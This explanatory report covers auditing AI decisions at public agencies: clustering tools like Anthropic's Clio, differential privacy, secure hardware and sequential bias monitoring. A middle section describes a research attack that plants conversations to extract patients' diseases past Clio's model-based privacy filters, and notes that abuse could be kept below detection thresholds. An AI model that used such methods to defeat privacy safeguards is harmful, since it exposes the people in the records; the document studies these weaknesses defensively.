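Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, although about 10% of conversations cover several topics. Anthropic therefore advises researchers not to use cluster size to measure how common something is. In the permit office, after using clustering to identify paperwork as a possible issue, the analyst should count the refusals again using a fixed definition, such as whether the letter mentions a missing document.

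Government decisions would probably not appear in this data. The pilot covered people on Anthropic's free and individual paid plans, but not customers using the Team and Enterprise plans or the API, which organisations use to connect their own software to Claude. An agency that used Claude to decide claims would almost certainly be one of those customers. The results published in 2024 also left them out. Anthropic does run the tool on some API traffic for safety investigations, but only a few authorised staff see the results, and it excludes some organisations whose agreements prevent it from keeping their data.

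The public therefore can't rely on an AI company's usage reports to learn how a government's AI treats people. The agency, or an auditor with access to its log, would have to do the clustering. They would have better data, because the company may see only what the AI recommended, while the log should also record what the official decided. An auditor with the legal right to open case files could also read a sample from each cluster, which the pilot's researchers could not do.

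### Greek decisions and American disability appeals

Greece already publishes the kind of records outsiders would need. Its transparency platform, Diavgeia, holds more than 71 million decisions by ministries, municipalities and other public bodies, including decisions on contracts, budgets and hiring. Antoniou, Filandrianos and colleagues converted about a million of them from 2021 into text that software can analyse (*A Greek Government Decisions Dataset for Public-Sector Analysis and Insight*, 2025).

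Antoniou and colleagues also turned the documents into vectors and grouped them with k-means, using between 5 and 100 clusters. In the vast majority of clusters, the most central document was built from a standard template. They were looking for templates, but anyone who clusters the full text of official decisions is likely to find them too. Two refusals can look almost identical because the agency used the same form, even if its reasons were quite different. Clustering a short summary of the reason, as Clio would, should reduce this problem.

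Antoniou and colleagues propose an "AI Public Decision Auditor" that would check decisions as the government publishes them. It would flag unusual spending, missing signatures, contradictions with earlier decisions, and suspicious clusters of decisions around elections. Nobody has built it yet, and the 2021 data can't be used to test the election check because Greece had no national election that year. A burst of spending before an election could also have an ordinary cause, such as a budget deadline.

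The US Social Security Administration was clustering disability cases well before Clio existed. It had good reason to look for patterns, because its judges awarded benefits at very different rates. Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, report that in 2018 one judge awarded benefits in 8% of cases while another in the same region did so in 98%. Offices assign cases to judges at random, and the overall variation was far greater than chance could explain.

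The agency's Appeals Council, which reviews the judges' decisions, first had to turn those decisions into usable data. Ray and Lubbers (2015) explain in *A Government Success Story* that for each case, its staff answered structured questions from a set of more than 500. Analysts then looked for anomalies using clustering, regressions and colour-coded tables called heat maps.

When a pattern emerged, the council could order a "focused review". Lawyers examined at least 60 of the cases involved, read a smaller number in depth, agreed on what had happened and reported to senior managers. The usual remedy was training, since the council generally assumed people were making honest mistakes. If nearly everyone made the same mistake, the council took that as a sign that the policy was unclear.

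One of the heat maps resembles the table for the invented permit office. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reproduces a sample of it, which shows how often each federal district court cited each reason for sending cases back to the agency. The percentages are shares of the cases sent back, not of all the appeals a court heard, so they don't show whether a court was unusually strict about a particular issue.

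The council also tried using clustering so that staff could work through similar appeals one after another. The software grouped pending cases by facts such as the claimant's age, impairment and state. Each person kept the same cases but received them in a different order.

The reported benefits are hard to trust. *Government by Algorithm* (2020) reports a 12% reduction in processing time and 7.5% fewer drafts returned for correction, while Engstrom and Ho report a 7% gain in productivity and 12.5% fewer errors. Participation was voluntary, so it may have attracted the keenest staff. *Government by Algorithm* also notes that it is unclear how the agency calculated the effects.

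Ray helped run the council and co-wrote the chapter with Glaze, so much of this history comes from people describing their own work. They were looking for legal errors and don't report searching for political bias. But their account shows that a large agency can find an odd pattern in its data and then have lawyers read the files.

It also shows that finding a pattern may not help the people affected. Under the agency's rules, the council could not choose which cases to correct based on the judge or office that handled them. It could still review one judge's work to learn from it and give feedback, but Ray and Lubbers report that these reviews did not change the outcomes of the individual decisions.

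### Too few cases to form a cluster

Clustering is poor at finding rare events. Suppose the benefits agency's AI wrongly refuses ten journalists, and their vectors each lie 3 units from the nearest centre. Giving them their own centre would reduce J by at most 10 × 3² = 90. Splitting a group of 1,000 ordinary refusals would reduce J by 200 if it lowered their average squared distance by just 0.2. Minimising J would therefore put the extra centre among the ordinary refusals and leave the journalists grouped with other people.

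Using more clusters helps up to a point, but it gives the analyst more to read and leaves fewer cases in each cluster. Under its usual privacy rules, Clio also discards very small clusters. Tamkin and colleagues warn that the tool is not useful for finding rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and can't prove that a pattern is absent.

Someone who knew the settings could also keep an abuse small enough to avoid detection, so Anthropic doesn't publish the values of k it uses.

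## Can decisions be analysed without exposing the people in them?

A decision log holds details of people's income, health and housing, and clustering its entries can group together the refusals of everyone who protested. An analyst who wants to show that the agency mistreated those people could end up giving a hostile minister a list of them. Removing names doesn't solve this, because neighbours can easily recognise a 47-year-old claimant with a rare illness in a small village.

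One protection is to filter out identifying details at several stages, so that a later stage may catch details an earlier one missed. Another, *differential privacy*, adds random noise to the published results, which mathematically limits how much anyone can learn from them about one person.

### Filtering out personal details

Clio, Anthropic's tool for clustering conversations, protects privacy in four steps. The model that summarises each conversation leaves out private information, and software then discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. The model that describes the clusters is also told to omit private details, and a last model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains them. Tamkin and colleagues also treat facts about small groups, such as a village of 100 people or a business of 15, as private. When they tested Clio on 5,000 conversations,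 they found no private information in the final clusters. They offer no mathematical guarantee of privacy, because such guarantees are difficult to apply to rich written descriptions.

Filtering works badly if the summaries quote the records. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) generated 3,000 artificial conversations and planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and similar strings in about 60% of them. Software then clustered the conversations and described each cluster by quoting examples from it. Planted strings appeared in the descriptions of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any.

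Mehta then withheld clusters of fewer than 25 conversations and used software to blank out anything that looked like contact details. This stopped the leaks but cut the number of published clusters by 41%, from 54 to 32. The test was fairly easy to pass, because the planted strings were in a format the software searched for. It would have missed a description like "the baker who spoke at the March rally". A cluster of 25 conversations may also come from fewer than 25 people.

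### Testing the filters with an attack

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested whether Clio's filters could withstand a deliberate attack. The researchers attacked a copy on their own computers, not Anthropic's live system. In each of 100 trials, they added an artificial medical conversation to 1,000 real ones from a public collection. The simulated attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and could add other conversations to the data. The attacker then tried to learn the patient's disease from the published cluster descriptions.

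In the worst case, where the copy of Clio ran on Alibaba's Qwen models, the attacker confidently named a disease in 65% of the trials and was nearly always right. With Claude models, for which Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions, the attacker was confident in only 17% of trials but was right in all of those. An attacker who always gave an answer was right 39% of the time with Claude, compared with 22% for someone who guessed from the age, gender and symptom alone.

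The attack worked less often on larger collections. With 100,000 conversations, Claude models and five known symptoms, the attacker confidently extracted the disease in 2% of cases, again without a mistake. Across all the models, the final privacy check flagged none of the 163 clusters from which the attacker had confidently extracted a disease, and it gave more than half of them the highest privacy rating.

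Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, commented on how feasible the attack would be, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. The researchers doubt that these measures will be enough without a formal guarantee.

In August 2026, Anthropic published the results of an outside audit. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credit to try to identify people from the clusters that Anthropic had shared with three outside research teams. They identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project because the description repeated some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially.

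The audit assumed an attacker who works only from published results. Anthropic considers planting conversations impractical, because the attacker wouldn't know the question or timing of a study. The planted conversations would also have to be picked at random from a huge volume of traffic, and then get past automated and human review.

Annamalai and colleagues object that the outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. Anthropic considered a malicious researcher, but only one who tries to extract private details through the study's questions. Annamalai and colleagues also argue that audits are most informative when they assume a stronger attacker than currently seems practical.

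The two results are compatible. The audit shows that one set of published clusters withstood one team for two weeks, and the attack shows that the same kind of filter can fail if an attacker adds records. Outsiders would probably find it harder to plant false benefit claims than false chats, since a claim usually requires a real identity. A complaints service that accepts anonymous messages could be as vulnerable as a chatbot.

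### How differential privacy works

Even plain counts can expose someone. Suppose one table shows that the benefits agency refused 7 of the 20 claimants in a village, and another shows that it refused 6 of the 19 who are under 65. Anyone who knows the village's one older claimant can work out that the agency refused that person. Withholding small numbers doesn't always help, because readers can sometimes recover them by subtraction, as Anthropic acknowledges about its own data.

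Differential privacy makes the published result partly random, so that nobody can do this subtraction reliably. Let x be the log, and let x′ be the same log with one record added or removed. A method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if the following holds for every such pair of logs and every set of possible results E:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The smaller the privacy parameter ε (epsilon), the stricter the guarantee. The other parameter, δ (delta), allows a very small chance of exceeding the limit, and can be zero for simple counts. If ε is 1, no result is more than about 2.7 (e^ε) times as likely with someone's record in the log as without it. A reader who thought there was a 50% chance that a neighbour's claim was in the log could become at most 73% sure, whatever else the reader knew.

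The standard method for a count is the *Laplace mechanism*. It adds a random number z, drawn from this distribution:

p(z) = (1 / 2b) × e^(−|z| / b), where b = Δ / ε

Here Δ is the most that one record can change the result, which is 1 for a count. Adding one record therefore shifts the curve of possible results by at most 1, which changes the probability of any particular result by a factor of at most e^(1/b), or e^ε. The noise has a standard deviation of √2 × b, or about 1.4 if ε is 1. The seven refusals in the village might be published as six or nine, so a reader who subtracts one table from the other can no longer tell what happened to the older claimant.

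How much this matters depends on the size of the group. The table below shows the typical error in an approval rate of 70%, in percentage points, assuming that the number of claims is already public:

| Claims | Noise if ε = 1 | Noise if ε = 0.1 | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.1 | 71 | 10.2 |
| 500 | 0.28 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 5,000 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.65 |

The standard error of the agency's 3-point gap was 0.93 points, and adding noise with an ε of 1 leaves it at 0.93. In the village, the noise alone is 7 points. But chance variation among 20 claims is already about 10 points, so an analyst could not have detected a small bias there even without the noise. The noise is a bigger problem if the analyst wants to report exactly what happened to those 20 people.

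### The privacy budget

The guarantee weakens with each release. If the agency published the same count 100 times with fresh noise, readers could average the results and typically get within about 0.14 of the true number. In the worst case, the values of ε for separate releases about the same people add up, so analysts set a limit on the total, called the *privacy budget*.

If the monitors publish 12 breakdowns of the same year's approvals, such as by office, age and type of benefit, each with an ε of 1, the total ε is 12. A reader who started with even odds about someone could then, in theory, become more than 99.999% sure. To keep the total at 1, the monitors would have to give each breakdown an ε of 1/12. The noise on each count would then have a standard deviation of 17 claims, which is 0.34 percentage points for 5,000 claims and 85 points for the village.

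The ε values of releases about different claims don't add up in this way. The monitors can publish counts for government districts and opposition districts at an ε of 1 each, and the total for any claim is still 1, because each claim is in only one of the counts. The same applies to monthly figures that cover only new claims. But this limits the total for each claim, and a person can have many claims. Someone who files a new one every month appears in 12 releases a year, so their total for the year is 12.

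NIST, the US standards agency, says that the Census Bureau and large technology companies have used differential privacy successfully, but that a lack of standards can make it hard to use well. A vendor might claim, for example, that its software makes it impossible to identify anyone. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's guidance on assessing such claims. An agency that buys a differential privacy system should at least ask what ε is, what period it covers, and whether the guarantee protects a record or a person.

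### Clustering with a guarantee

Adding noise to written descriptions is much harder than adding it to counts. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, built a system like Clio whose privacy guarantee doesn't depend on how well a language model follows instructions. Like Clio, Urania summarises each conversation and turns the summary into a vector. It then works as follows:

1. A differentially private version of k-means finds the cluster centres.
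2. Software counts the conversations nearest to each centre, adds noise to the counts and drops clusters that appear too small.
3. A language model picks up to five keywords for each of a sample of conversations in the cluster, from a fixed list of about 200. Software adds noise to the keyword counts.
4. A language model describes the cluster from its most common keywords, without seeing any conversations.

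The last step uses none of the privacy budget, because anything computed only from a differentially private result has the same protection. The total ε is the sum of the ε values for the other steps, including the step that creates the keyword list if that step uses the same conversations.

Liu and colleagues measured how many of the topics found by a simplified Clio also appeared in Urania's results. Urania captured 91% of them with no noise added, 72% at the weakest privacy setting and 8% at the strongest. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest setting to 300 at the strongest, largely because the private k-means put many centres where there were few conversations.

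Even the strongest of these settings is looser than the ε of 1 in the benefits example. Its parts add up to an ε of 5, which allows a result to be about 150 times as likely with someone's conversation as without it. The weakest setting adds up to 17, which allows a factor of 24 million and so guarantees almost no privacy.

The descriptions also become vaguer. When someone asked whether the AI spoke Russian, the simplified Clio described the conversation as "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania described it as "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A vague description could also hide a cluster of refusals for "public conduct" if the keyword list had no word for it. Noise can also push an empty cluster over the minimum size. Urania then describes it with random keywords, which gives the analyst a false lead.

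Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on Urania. With an ε of 25, the attacker's confident answers were right 15% to 51% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 100% for Clio. With weaker noise (an ε of 50), they were right 58% to 100% of the time. Even fairly weak noise helped, because Urania sometimes named a disease that nobody in the cluster had.

In *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, Razeghi (2026) counts concepts from a list rather than discovering new categories. The list must come from public data or a separate set of records. Software matches each record to up to three concepts, with weights totalling at most 1. It adds up the weights for each concept, adds noise and publishes the ten largest totals. A language model writes a report from this "semantic plan" alone, and a program rejects any statement that the plan doesn't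 support.

Each record adds at most 1 in total across the whole list, so Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 per concept is enough for an ε of 1, even with 200 concepts. Capping each person's total weight before adding the noise can also protect people who have several records.

Razeghi tested the method on 2,000 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, with an ε of 1, and had an AI judge score the reports from 1 to 5:

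| Method | Coverage | Insight | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic plan | 4.67 | 3.67 | 4.67 |
| Urania-style clustering | 4.33 | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Noisy keyword counts | 5.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| Noisy counts of the bureau's own complaint categories | 5.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 |

The simplest method, counting complaints in each of the bureau's existing categories, did at least as well as the others on every score. This is weak evidence, because the judge saw only three reports per method and compared each with what that method had released, not with the original complaints. Still, an agency that already records a clear reason for each decision may not need anything more complex than counts with noise added.

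A fixed list of categories can't reveal one that nobody thought of. A sensible compromise would be to let a few authorised analysts cluster the records privately, then publish noisy counts of what they find. In the invented permit office, noise that added or subtracted a couple of refusals would barely change the contrast between protests and other events.

The noise protects only the counts, so the choice of categories can still expose people. If the analysts created the category "refused for public conduct" after reading this year's log, its name alone reveals something about the people in it. They could avoid this by taking the category from last year's log and using it to count this year's decisions.

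### Oversight and surveillance

None of this protects people from whoever runs the analysis. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it drops the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and staff can trace results back to individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues explain that the company does this so it can act against users who break its rules. Even research results can lead to enforcement, because Anthropic passes the aggregated data to its safeguards team when the results reveal violations, according to its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026).

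A benefits monitor would also need to trace results, because somebody has to get from the cluster to the case files to reopen the 140 invented refusals for "public conduct". But a minister could use the same link to find 140 people who had protested, or cluster claimants' letters to find out who was organising a campaign. The software would be the same in both cases, so the risk depends on who can search, what they may search for and what they may do with the names.

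One partial safeguard is to cluster the agency's stated reasons instead of anything the claimants wrote. Another is to have a separate body hold the file that links records to names, and log every use of it. Removing information from the records is harder, because an analyst can hardly look for partisan bias without knowing where people live.

### Harm without identifying anyone

Suppose the AI refused all 20 claims from the village. The published count might be 19 or 18, but readers could still tell that it had refused nearly everyone there, probably including a particular neighbour. This doesn't violate differential privacy, because readers would draw the same conclusion if the neighbour's record were missing from the log.

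Findings about larger groups can do harm in the same way. If noisy totals showed that most members of a tenants' union had informal tenancies, a hostile minister could harm them by tightening the tenancy rule, without knowing any of their names. Mehta warns that people may also stop asking for help with sensitive problems if they expect those problems to appear in a published summary, even an anonymous one.

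Anthropic treats it as a privacy harm to reveal something sensitive about the members of a recognisable religious congregation, but not to reveal a pattern among many anonymous users. It argues that research would lose much of its value without such patterns, and it addresses concerns about larger groups when each study is designed and approved. It sets no fixed minimum size for a safe group. Narrowing a cluster to 20 people who like swimming is much less worrying than narrowing it to 20 who want advice on ending a relationship.

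Monitors can't avoid findings about groups, because the purpose of their work is to produce them. But they can publish what the agency did rather than details about the claimants. For example, they could report that the AI refuses permits for protests over missing paperwork 13 times as often as it does for other events. This would embarrass the permit office without endangering the protest organisers, as a map of where they live would.

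### Computing on records that nobody can read

With all these methods, somebody still holds the readable records. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) discusses several ways to avoid this.

One option is to add noise to every record before it leaves its owner, but this makes the totals much less accurate. If each of 5,000 claims carried its own Laplace noise with an ε of 1, the noise in the total would have a standard deviation of 100 claims. That is 2 percentage points on the approval rate, compared with 0.03 if noise were added once to the total. On the gap between two groups of that size, it is 2.8 points, so a 3-point gap would be very hard to see.

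Another is *multi-party computation*, in which software splits each record among organisations that must not collude. They can calculate totals together, but none can read a record alone. This might suit a benefits agency and a statistics office that don't want to show each other their files. But it requires a lot of coordination, and fake participants can undermine it.

Google uses a third approach that relies on secure hardware. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted and can prove which program it is running. In the system Cheu and colleagues describe, people's devices encrypt their data before uploading it, and a key service, which also runs in secure hardware, gives the key only to approved programs. A small language model sorts each upload into a category, then software counts the uploads in each category and adds noise to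 the totals. Only these noisy totals leave the secure hardware. The key service also tracks how often each upload has contributed to a result, so that the operator can't exceed the privacy budget.

Google has used this system to study the topics of transcripts in its Recorder app. The code is open-source, and a public log lists the approved programs, so outsiders can check what Google allows to run. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data it can't read, would not need secure hardware. But *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) concluded that secure hardware was the only practical way to protect data while a large language model processed it.

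Secure hardware also has weaknesses. Cheu and colleagues warn that an operator might still learn something from the length of the encrypted data, a program's running time or its memory use. Users also have to trust that the hardware's manufacturer isn't secretly working with the operator.

Encryption could let an outside auditor run an agreed analysis of a benefits agency's decisions without seeing any claimant's file, and let the public check that the auditor ran the right program. It can't hide the files from the agency, which already has them. The public's check also wouldn't reveal whether the records were incomplete, for example if the agency had left 300 refusals out of the log.

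## How soon can a tilt be noticed without constant false alarms?

An analyst with lawful access to the log will want to read it often. If the benefits agency's AI starts favouring government districts in March, an annual report may not show it until the following January. But the significance tests used so far are designed for a single check of one agency, made after a number of claims fixed in advance. An analyst who checks every week, or checks hundreds of offices, will soon find gaps that are due only to chance.

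### Too many looks and too many offices

Suppose the AI is perfectly fair, and every week the analyst tests all the claims decided so far, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm each time. The measured gap fluctuates randomly, so each test adds a chance that it will exceed the alarm threshold. Over a year, the risk of at least one false alarm is about 32% with weekly tests and about 20% with monthly tests. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that an analyst who keeps checking forever is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

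Checking many units can also cause false alarms, even in a single day. A national system with 200 offices, each making five types of decision, requires 1,000 comparisons. If each is tested at the 5% significance level, about 50 will look biased even if every office is fair.

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. At the resulting 0.005% level, a gap must exceed about 4.1 standard errors, instead of 1.96, to raise an alarm. This keeps the risk of any false alarm below 5%, but it misses most of the real bias.

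A less strict remedy limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false. The analyst calculates a *p-value* for each comparison, the probability that luck alone would produce a gap at least that wide, and ranks the comparisons from smallest to largest p-value. To keep the false discovery rate below 10%, the analyst finds the last comparison whose p-value is no more than 10% × its rank / 1,000, then flags it and every comparison before it in the ranking.

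Suppose 50 of the 1,000 comparisons hide a real bias, each large enough that an ordinary test would catch it 80% of the time. The typical results are:

| Rule | Real biases flagged, out of 50 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5% level for every comparison | 40 | 48 |
| False discovery rate of 10% | 20 | 2 |
| Bonferroni correction | 5 | Almost always none |

Under the Bonferroni rule, each office would need about three times as many claims to get back to an 80% chance of detection. Most analysts would probably choose the middle row, because 15 more real findings justify two wasted investigations. A newspaper that planned to accuse a named office might prefer the last row.

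### Evidence that builds up case by case

These corrections still require someone to decide when to test. With sequential methods, the analyst updates the evidence after every case and can stop at any time. The oldest is the *sequential probability ratio test*, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945.

For the benefits agency, the analyst pairs each claim from a government district with a similar one from an opposition district. Pairs in which the AI approves or refuses both claims are uninformative. In the remaining pairs, the government district's claim should succeed half the time if the AI is fair. If the AI approves 70% of claims from government districts and 67% from opposition districts, that share should be 53.5%.

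The test keeps a running score, starting at 1, of how many times better the second explanation fits the pairs so far than the first. A split in favour of the government district multiplies the score by 53.5/50, or 1.07, and a split the other way by 46.5/50, or 0.93. To limit false alarms to about 5% and missed tilts to about 20%, the analyst declares a tilt if the score reaches 16 (0.80/0.05) and clears the AI if it falls to 0.21 (0.20/0.95).

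Wald's test is better suited to inspecting a batch of shells from a factory than to monitoring an AI's decisions at a government agency. The analyst has to choose in advance how large a gap to look for, and testing stops once the AI passes, even though the AI could change the next day.

### Betting that the AI is unfair

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, turn the same idea into a game that need not end. A sceptic starts with an imaginary £1 and bets on each pair before seeing the decisions. Each pair multiplies the sceptic's money by:

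1 + λ(G − O)

G is 1 if the AI approves the government district's claim and 0 if it refuses, and O is the same for the opposition district's claim. λ (lambda) is the share of the money at risk. If λ is 0.07, the money grows by 7% when only the government district's claimant succeeds, shrinks by 7% when only the opposition district's does, and otherwise stays the same. These are the multipliers from Wald's test. The sceptic raises the alarm when the £1 has grown to £20.

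This rule limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. Suppose 1,000 fair agencies each have a sceptic who starts with £1 and stops on reaching £20. A fair AI splits pairs equally often in either direction, so on average the bets neither make nor lose money, and the sceptics' expected total stays at £1,000 however long they play. No sceptic can hold less than nothing, so if more than 50 were expected to reach £20, the expected total would exceed £1,000. On average, therefore, at most 50 of the 1,000, or 5%, will ever raise an alarm. Checking more often doesn't add to the risk, because the calculation covers every moment at which a sceptic might reach £20. This result is called Ville's inequality.

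The limit applies only to luck, so the analyst still has to pair claims that are alike in the ways the law cares about.

The time to an alarm depends mainly on the size of the gap. The sceptic's money grows fastest when λ equals the gap divided by the share of pairs that split. For a 3-point gap, λ is 0.03/0.432, or about 0.07, and the money then grows by about 0.1% per pair on average. At that rate, £1 takes roughly 2,900 pairs to become £20.

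| Approval rates | Best λ | Average wait for the alarm | Time at 5,000 pairs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 60% | 0.22 | 270 pairs | 3 weeks |
| 70% and 67% | 0.07 | 2,900 pairs | 7 months |
| 70% and 69% | 0.02 | 25,400 pairs | 5 years |

Individual waits vary a lot. There is about one chance in seven that a 3-point tilt goes unnoticed for more than a year.

The sceptic doesn't know the size of the gap beforehand, and betting too much is worse than betting too little. A sceptic who expects a 10-point gap and sets λ at 0.22 will tend to lose money if the tilt is only 3 points, and may never raise the alarm. Chugg and colleagues instead start λ at zero and adjust it after each pair, using the results so far. With this method, the wait is somewhat longer than in the table.

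In experiments on credit, health insurance and US census data, ordinary tests repeated without correcting for the multiple looks occasionally detected bias sooner than the betting method. They did so only in settings where they raised a false alarm in more than half of the runs on a fair model. Halving the permitted risk of a false alarm at each new look fixed this but made the tests slower than betting.

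The sceptic has so far bet only that the AI favours the government's districts. To watch for a tilt in either direction, the analyst can bet half of the £1 each way. One half then has to grow 40-fold, which takes about 3,500 pairs for a 3-point gap. With the earlier fixed-sample test, the analyst needed 3,750 claims from each group and could look at the results only once.

An agency may also want to ignore very small gaps. Chugg and colleagues allow for this by subtracting a tolerance from G − O in every bet, but this slows detection. With a tolerance of 1 point, a one-way bet needs about 6,500 pairs to detect a 3-point gap, instead of 2,900. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) reports a similar problem with a version of Wald's approach. When a model's gap was close to the legal tolerance, the auditor often ran out of cases before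 reaching a conclusion.

*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) distinguishes between a guarantee that any single estimate is probably right and a guarantee that a whole series of estimates probably contains no wrong ones. An analyst who looks every week and acts on the worst result needs the second guarantee, so buyers of monitoring software should check which one it offers.

### When the tilt starts late

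Betting at a fixed λ works badly if the AI is fair at first. After a fair year, a sceptic who bets 7% on every pair will typically have less than a penny left. If a 3-point tilt then begins, the sceptic needs about 7,700 pairs, or a year and a half, to reach £20. Adjusting λ reduces the loss because the bets shrink while the AI is fair, but they have to grow again once a tilt begins.

The *CUSUM chart* (short for cumulative sum) solves this by never letting the score fall below zero:

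Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + sₜ)

Here sₜ is the logarithm of the multiplier for pair t. It is +0.067 if the pair favours the government district, −0.072 if the pair favours the opposition district and 0 otherwise. However long the AI was fair before a tilt began, the running total never has to rise by more than the distance from zero to the alarm line.

In exchange, the analyst gives up the 5% limit, because a CUSUM chart that runs long enough will always raise a false alarm. Analysts instead set the alarm line by how often, on average, they will accept one. A line at 4.7 gives the benefits agency a false alarm about once every 20 years. With that line, the chart catches a 3-point tilt about 3,500 pairs, or eight and a half months, after the tilt begins, regardless of when it begins.

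If each chart gives one false alarm every 20 years on average, the national system's 1,000 charts will give about 50 a year. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows that this problem can't be fixed completely. If no office ever changes, every alarm is false, so an analyst who waits for the first alarm and reports it will always be wrong, and a higher alarm threshold only delays the error.

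One approach limits the error in proportion to how long the monitoring is expected to last. An agency that accepts a 10% false discovery rate over an expected 50 months would set the limit at 0.2% per month. This approach also requires less evidence from each office when several offices look suspicious at once. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) warns that stricter methods can be very slow to detect a change that comes late, because their alarm thresholds rise over time.

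### The doctor whose paperwork looked normal

Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, killed more than 200 of his patients, most of them elderly, between 1975 and 1998. He signed death certificates that nobody challenged effectively for over two decades. The police caught him because he had badly forged a will.

The total number of death certificates Shipman signed was much more revealing than any single certificate. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes a review that compared this total with the number expected based on other local doctors. The review estimated 224 excess deaths among patients aged 65 or over, almost exactly the number of victims of that age whom a public inquiry later confirmed.

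In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (2003), Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues calculated when monitoring could have raised the alarm. The test for a doctor whose patients die at twice the expected rate adds 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) for each death and subtracts the number of deaths expected. With 20 deaths where 10 were expected, the score is 3.9, which means the figures are almost 50 times as likely under a doubled death rate as under the expected one.

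Monitoring would have raised an alarm about Shipman in 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and the comparison group, so the choice of baseline could shift the alarm by 12 years. An alarm in 1985 would have come 13 years before his arrest and before most of the murders, but nobody at the time had data on the death rates of individual doctors' patients.

Monitoring would also have cast suspicion on innocent doctors. *Following Shipman*, a pilot study of 1,009 family doctors, ran CUSUM charts on deaths from 1993 to 1999. The alarm line was crossed by 33 doctors, and a stricter line by 12, including Shipman. Spiegelhalter and Best report that the other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their figures. At that rate, the stricter line would have cast suspicion on about 300 innocent doctors among all 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales. According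 to evidence given to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a public inquiry into the deaths of babies at an English hospital, the CUSUM chart would have flagged Shipman about 18 months before anyone raised concerns.

*Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes a much larger system that England's health regulator later built. The system could scan around 200,000 CUSUM charts for unusual numbers of hospital deaths, and it produced about 30 alerts every quarter. The regulator found that keeping false discoveries below 10% usually required a p-value cutoff of about 0.001. It fixed the cutoff there because one that changes with the data is hard to explain to the public.

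Staff first checked whether an alert was likely to reflect record-keeping or unusually ill patients. They raised 42 of the 85 alerts in the year to July 2008 with the hospitals. The Mid Staffordshire hospital trust repeatedly blamed its alerts on coding problems, but an investigation that began in March 2008 found sustained excess deaths and many organisational failures. A benefits monitor should expect similar explanations from an agency, and many of them will be true.

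### An update can change every office overnight

An AI update can change how every office makes decisions on the same day, which rarely happens with two hundred human officials. This makes some of the hospital methods less useful. The English regulator could compare a hospital with its own past or with other hospitals, but if an update tilts every office by the same 3 points, a comparison between offices will show nothing unusual.

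A tilt shared across offices is much easier to find in the pooled records. If the national system decides a million claims a year, each of its 1,000 charts gets about 500 pairs a year. Detecting a 3-point tilt requires 2,900 pairs, which takes nearly six years on a single chart but about two days with all the offices combined. But the pooled chart would miss a minister's interference with a single office, so the analyst needs both the pooled and the separate charts.

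The log needs to record which version of the AI decided each claim. When the version changes, the analyst should start a new chart or give the sceptic a new £1, because results from the old version are weak evidence about the new one. Chugg and colleagues show that the 5% limit on false alarms holds across updates without a restart, provided that every version is fair. But a restart can catch a tilt in the new version sooner, because the sceptic may have lost nearly all their money betting against a fair old version.

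When the analyst resets the evidence for a new version, the standard of comparison should not be reset with it. If the new version's first month defines normal, any tilt that arrived with the update will be counted as normal. A short baseline can also be unrepresentative by chance. Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe an English hospital trust whose infection target was based on a single year with 23 cases, after 37 the year before. The trust had 40, 41 and 38 cases in the next three years and missed its target each time.

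Claims can change as well as software. In a recession, the agency might refuse more people everywhere without treating the parties any differently. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) addresses a similar problem in monitoring models that score loans for risk. Its monthly test takes the overall count as given and checks only whether differences in scores still match differences in outcomes.

Frequent updates to the AI could defeat the monitoring. An agency that changes its AI every month decides only about 417 pairs with each version, far too few to detect a 3-point tilt. If the chart restarts with each version and each restart carries a 5% risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one false alarm over 12 versions could reach 46%. The analyst could restart one chart with each version and keep another running across all of them, with stricter alarm lines to limit the overall risk of false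 alarms.

Software can be checked more quickly than human officials because the agency can run last year's 10,000 claims through both the old and new versions before an update goes live, then look at the decisions that change. Suppose 350 do, of which 250 help government districts relative to opposition districts and 100 do the opposite. A neutral update would produce about 175 of each, and chance would rarely move either number by more than 20. The resulting gap between the districts could be the same 3 points that takes months to detect in new claims, but the analyst can find it before the new version decides any real claims.

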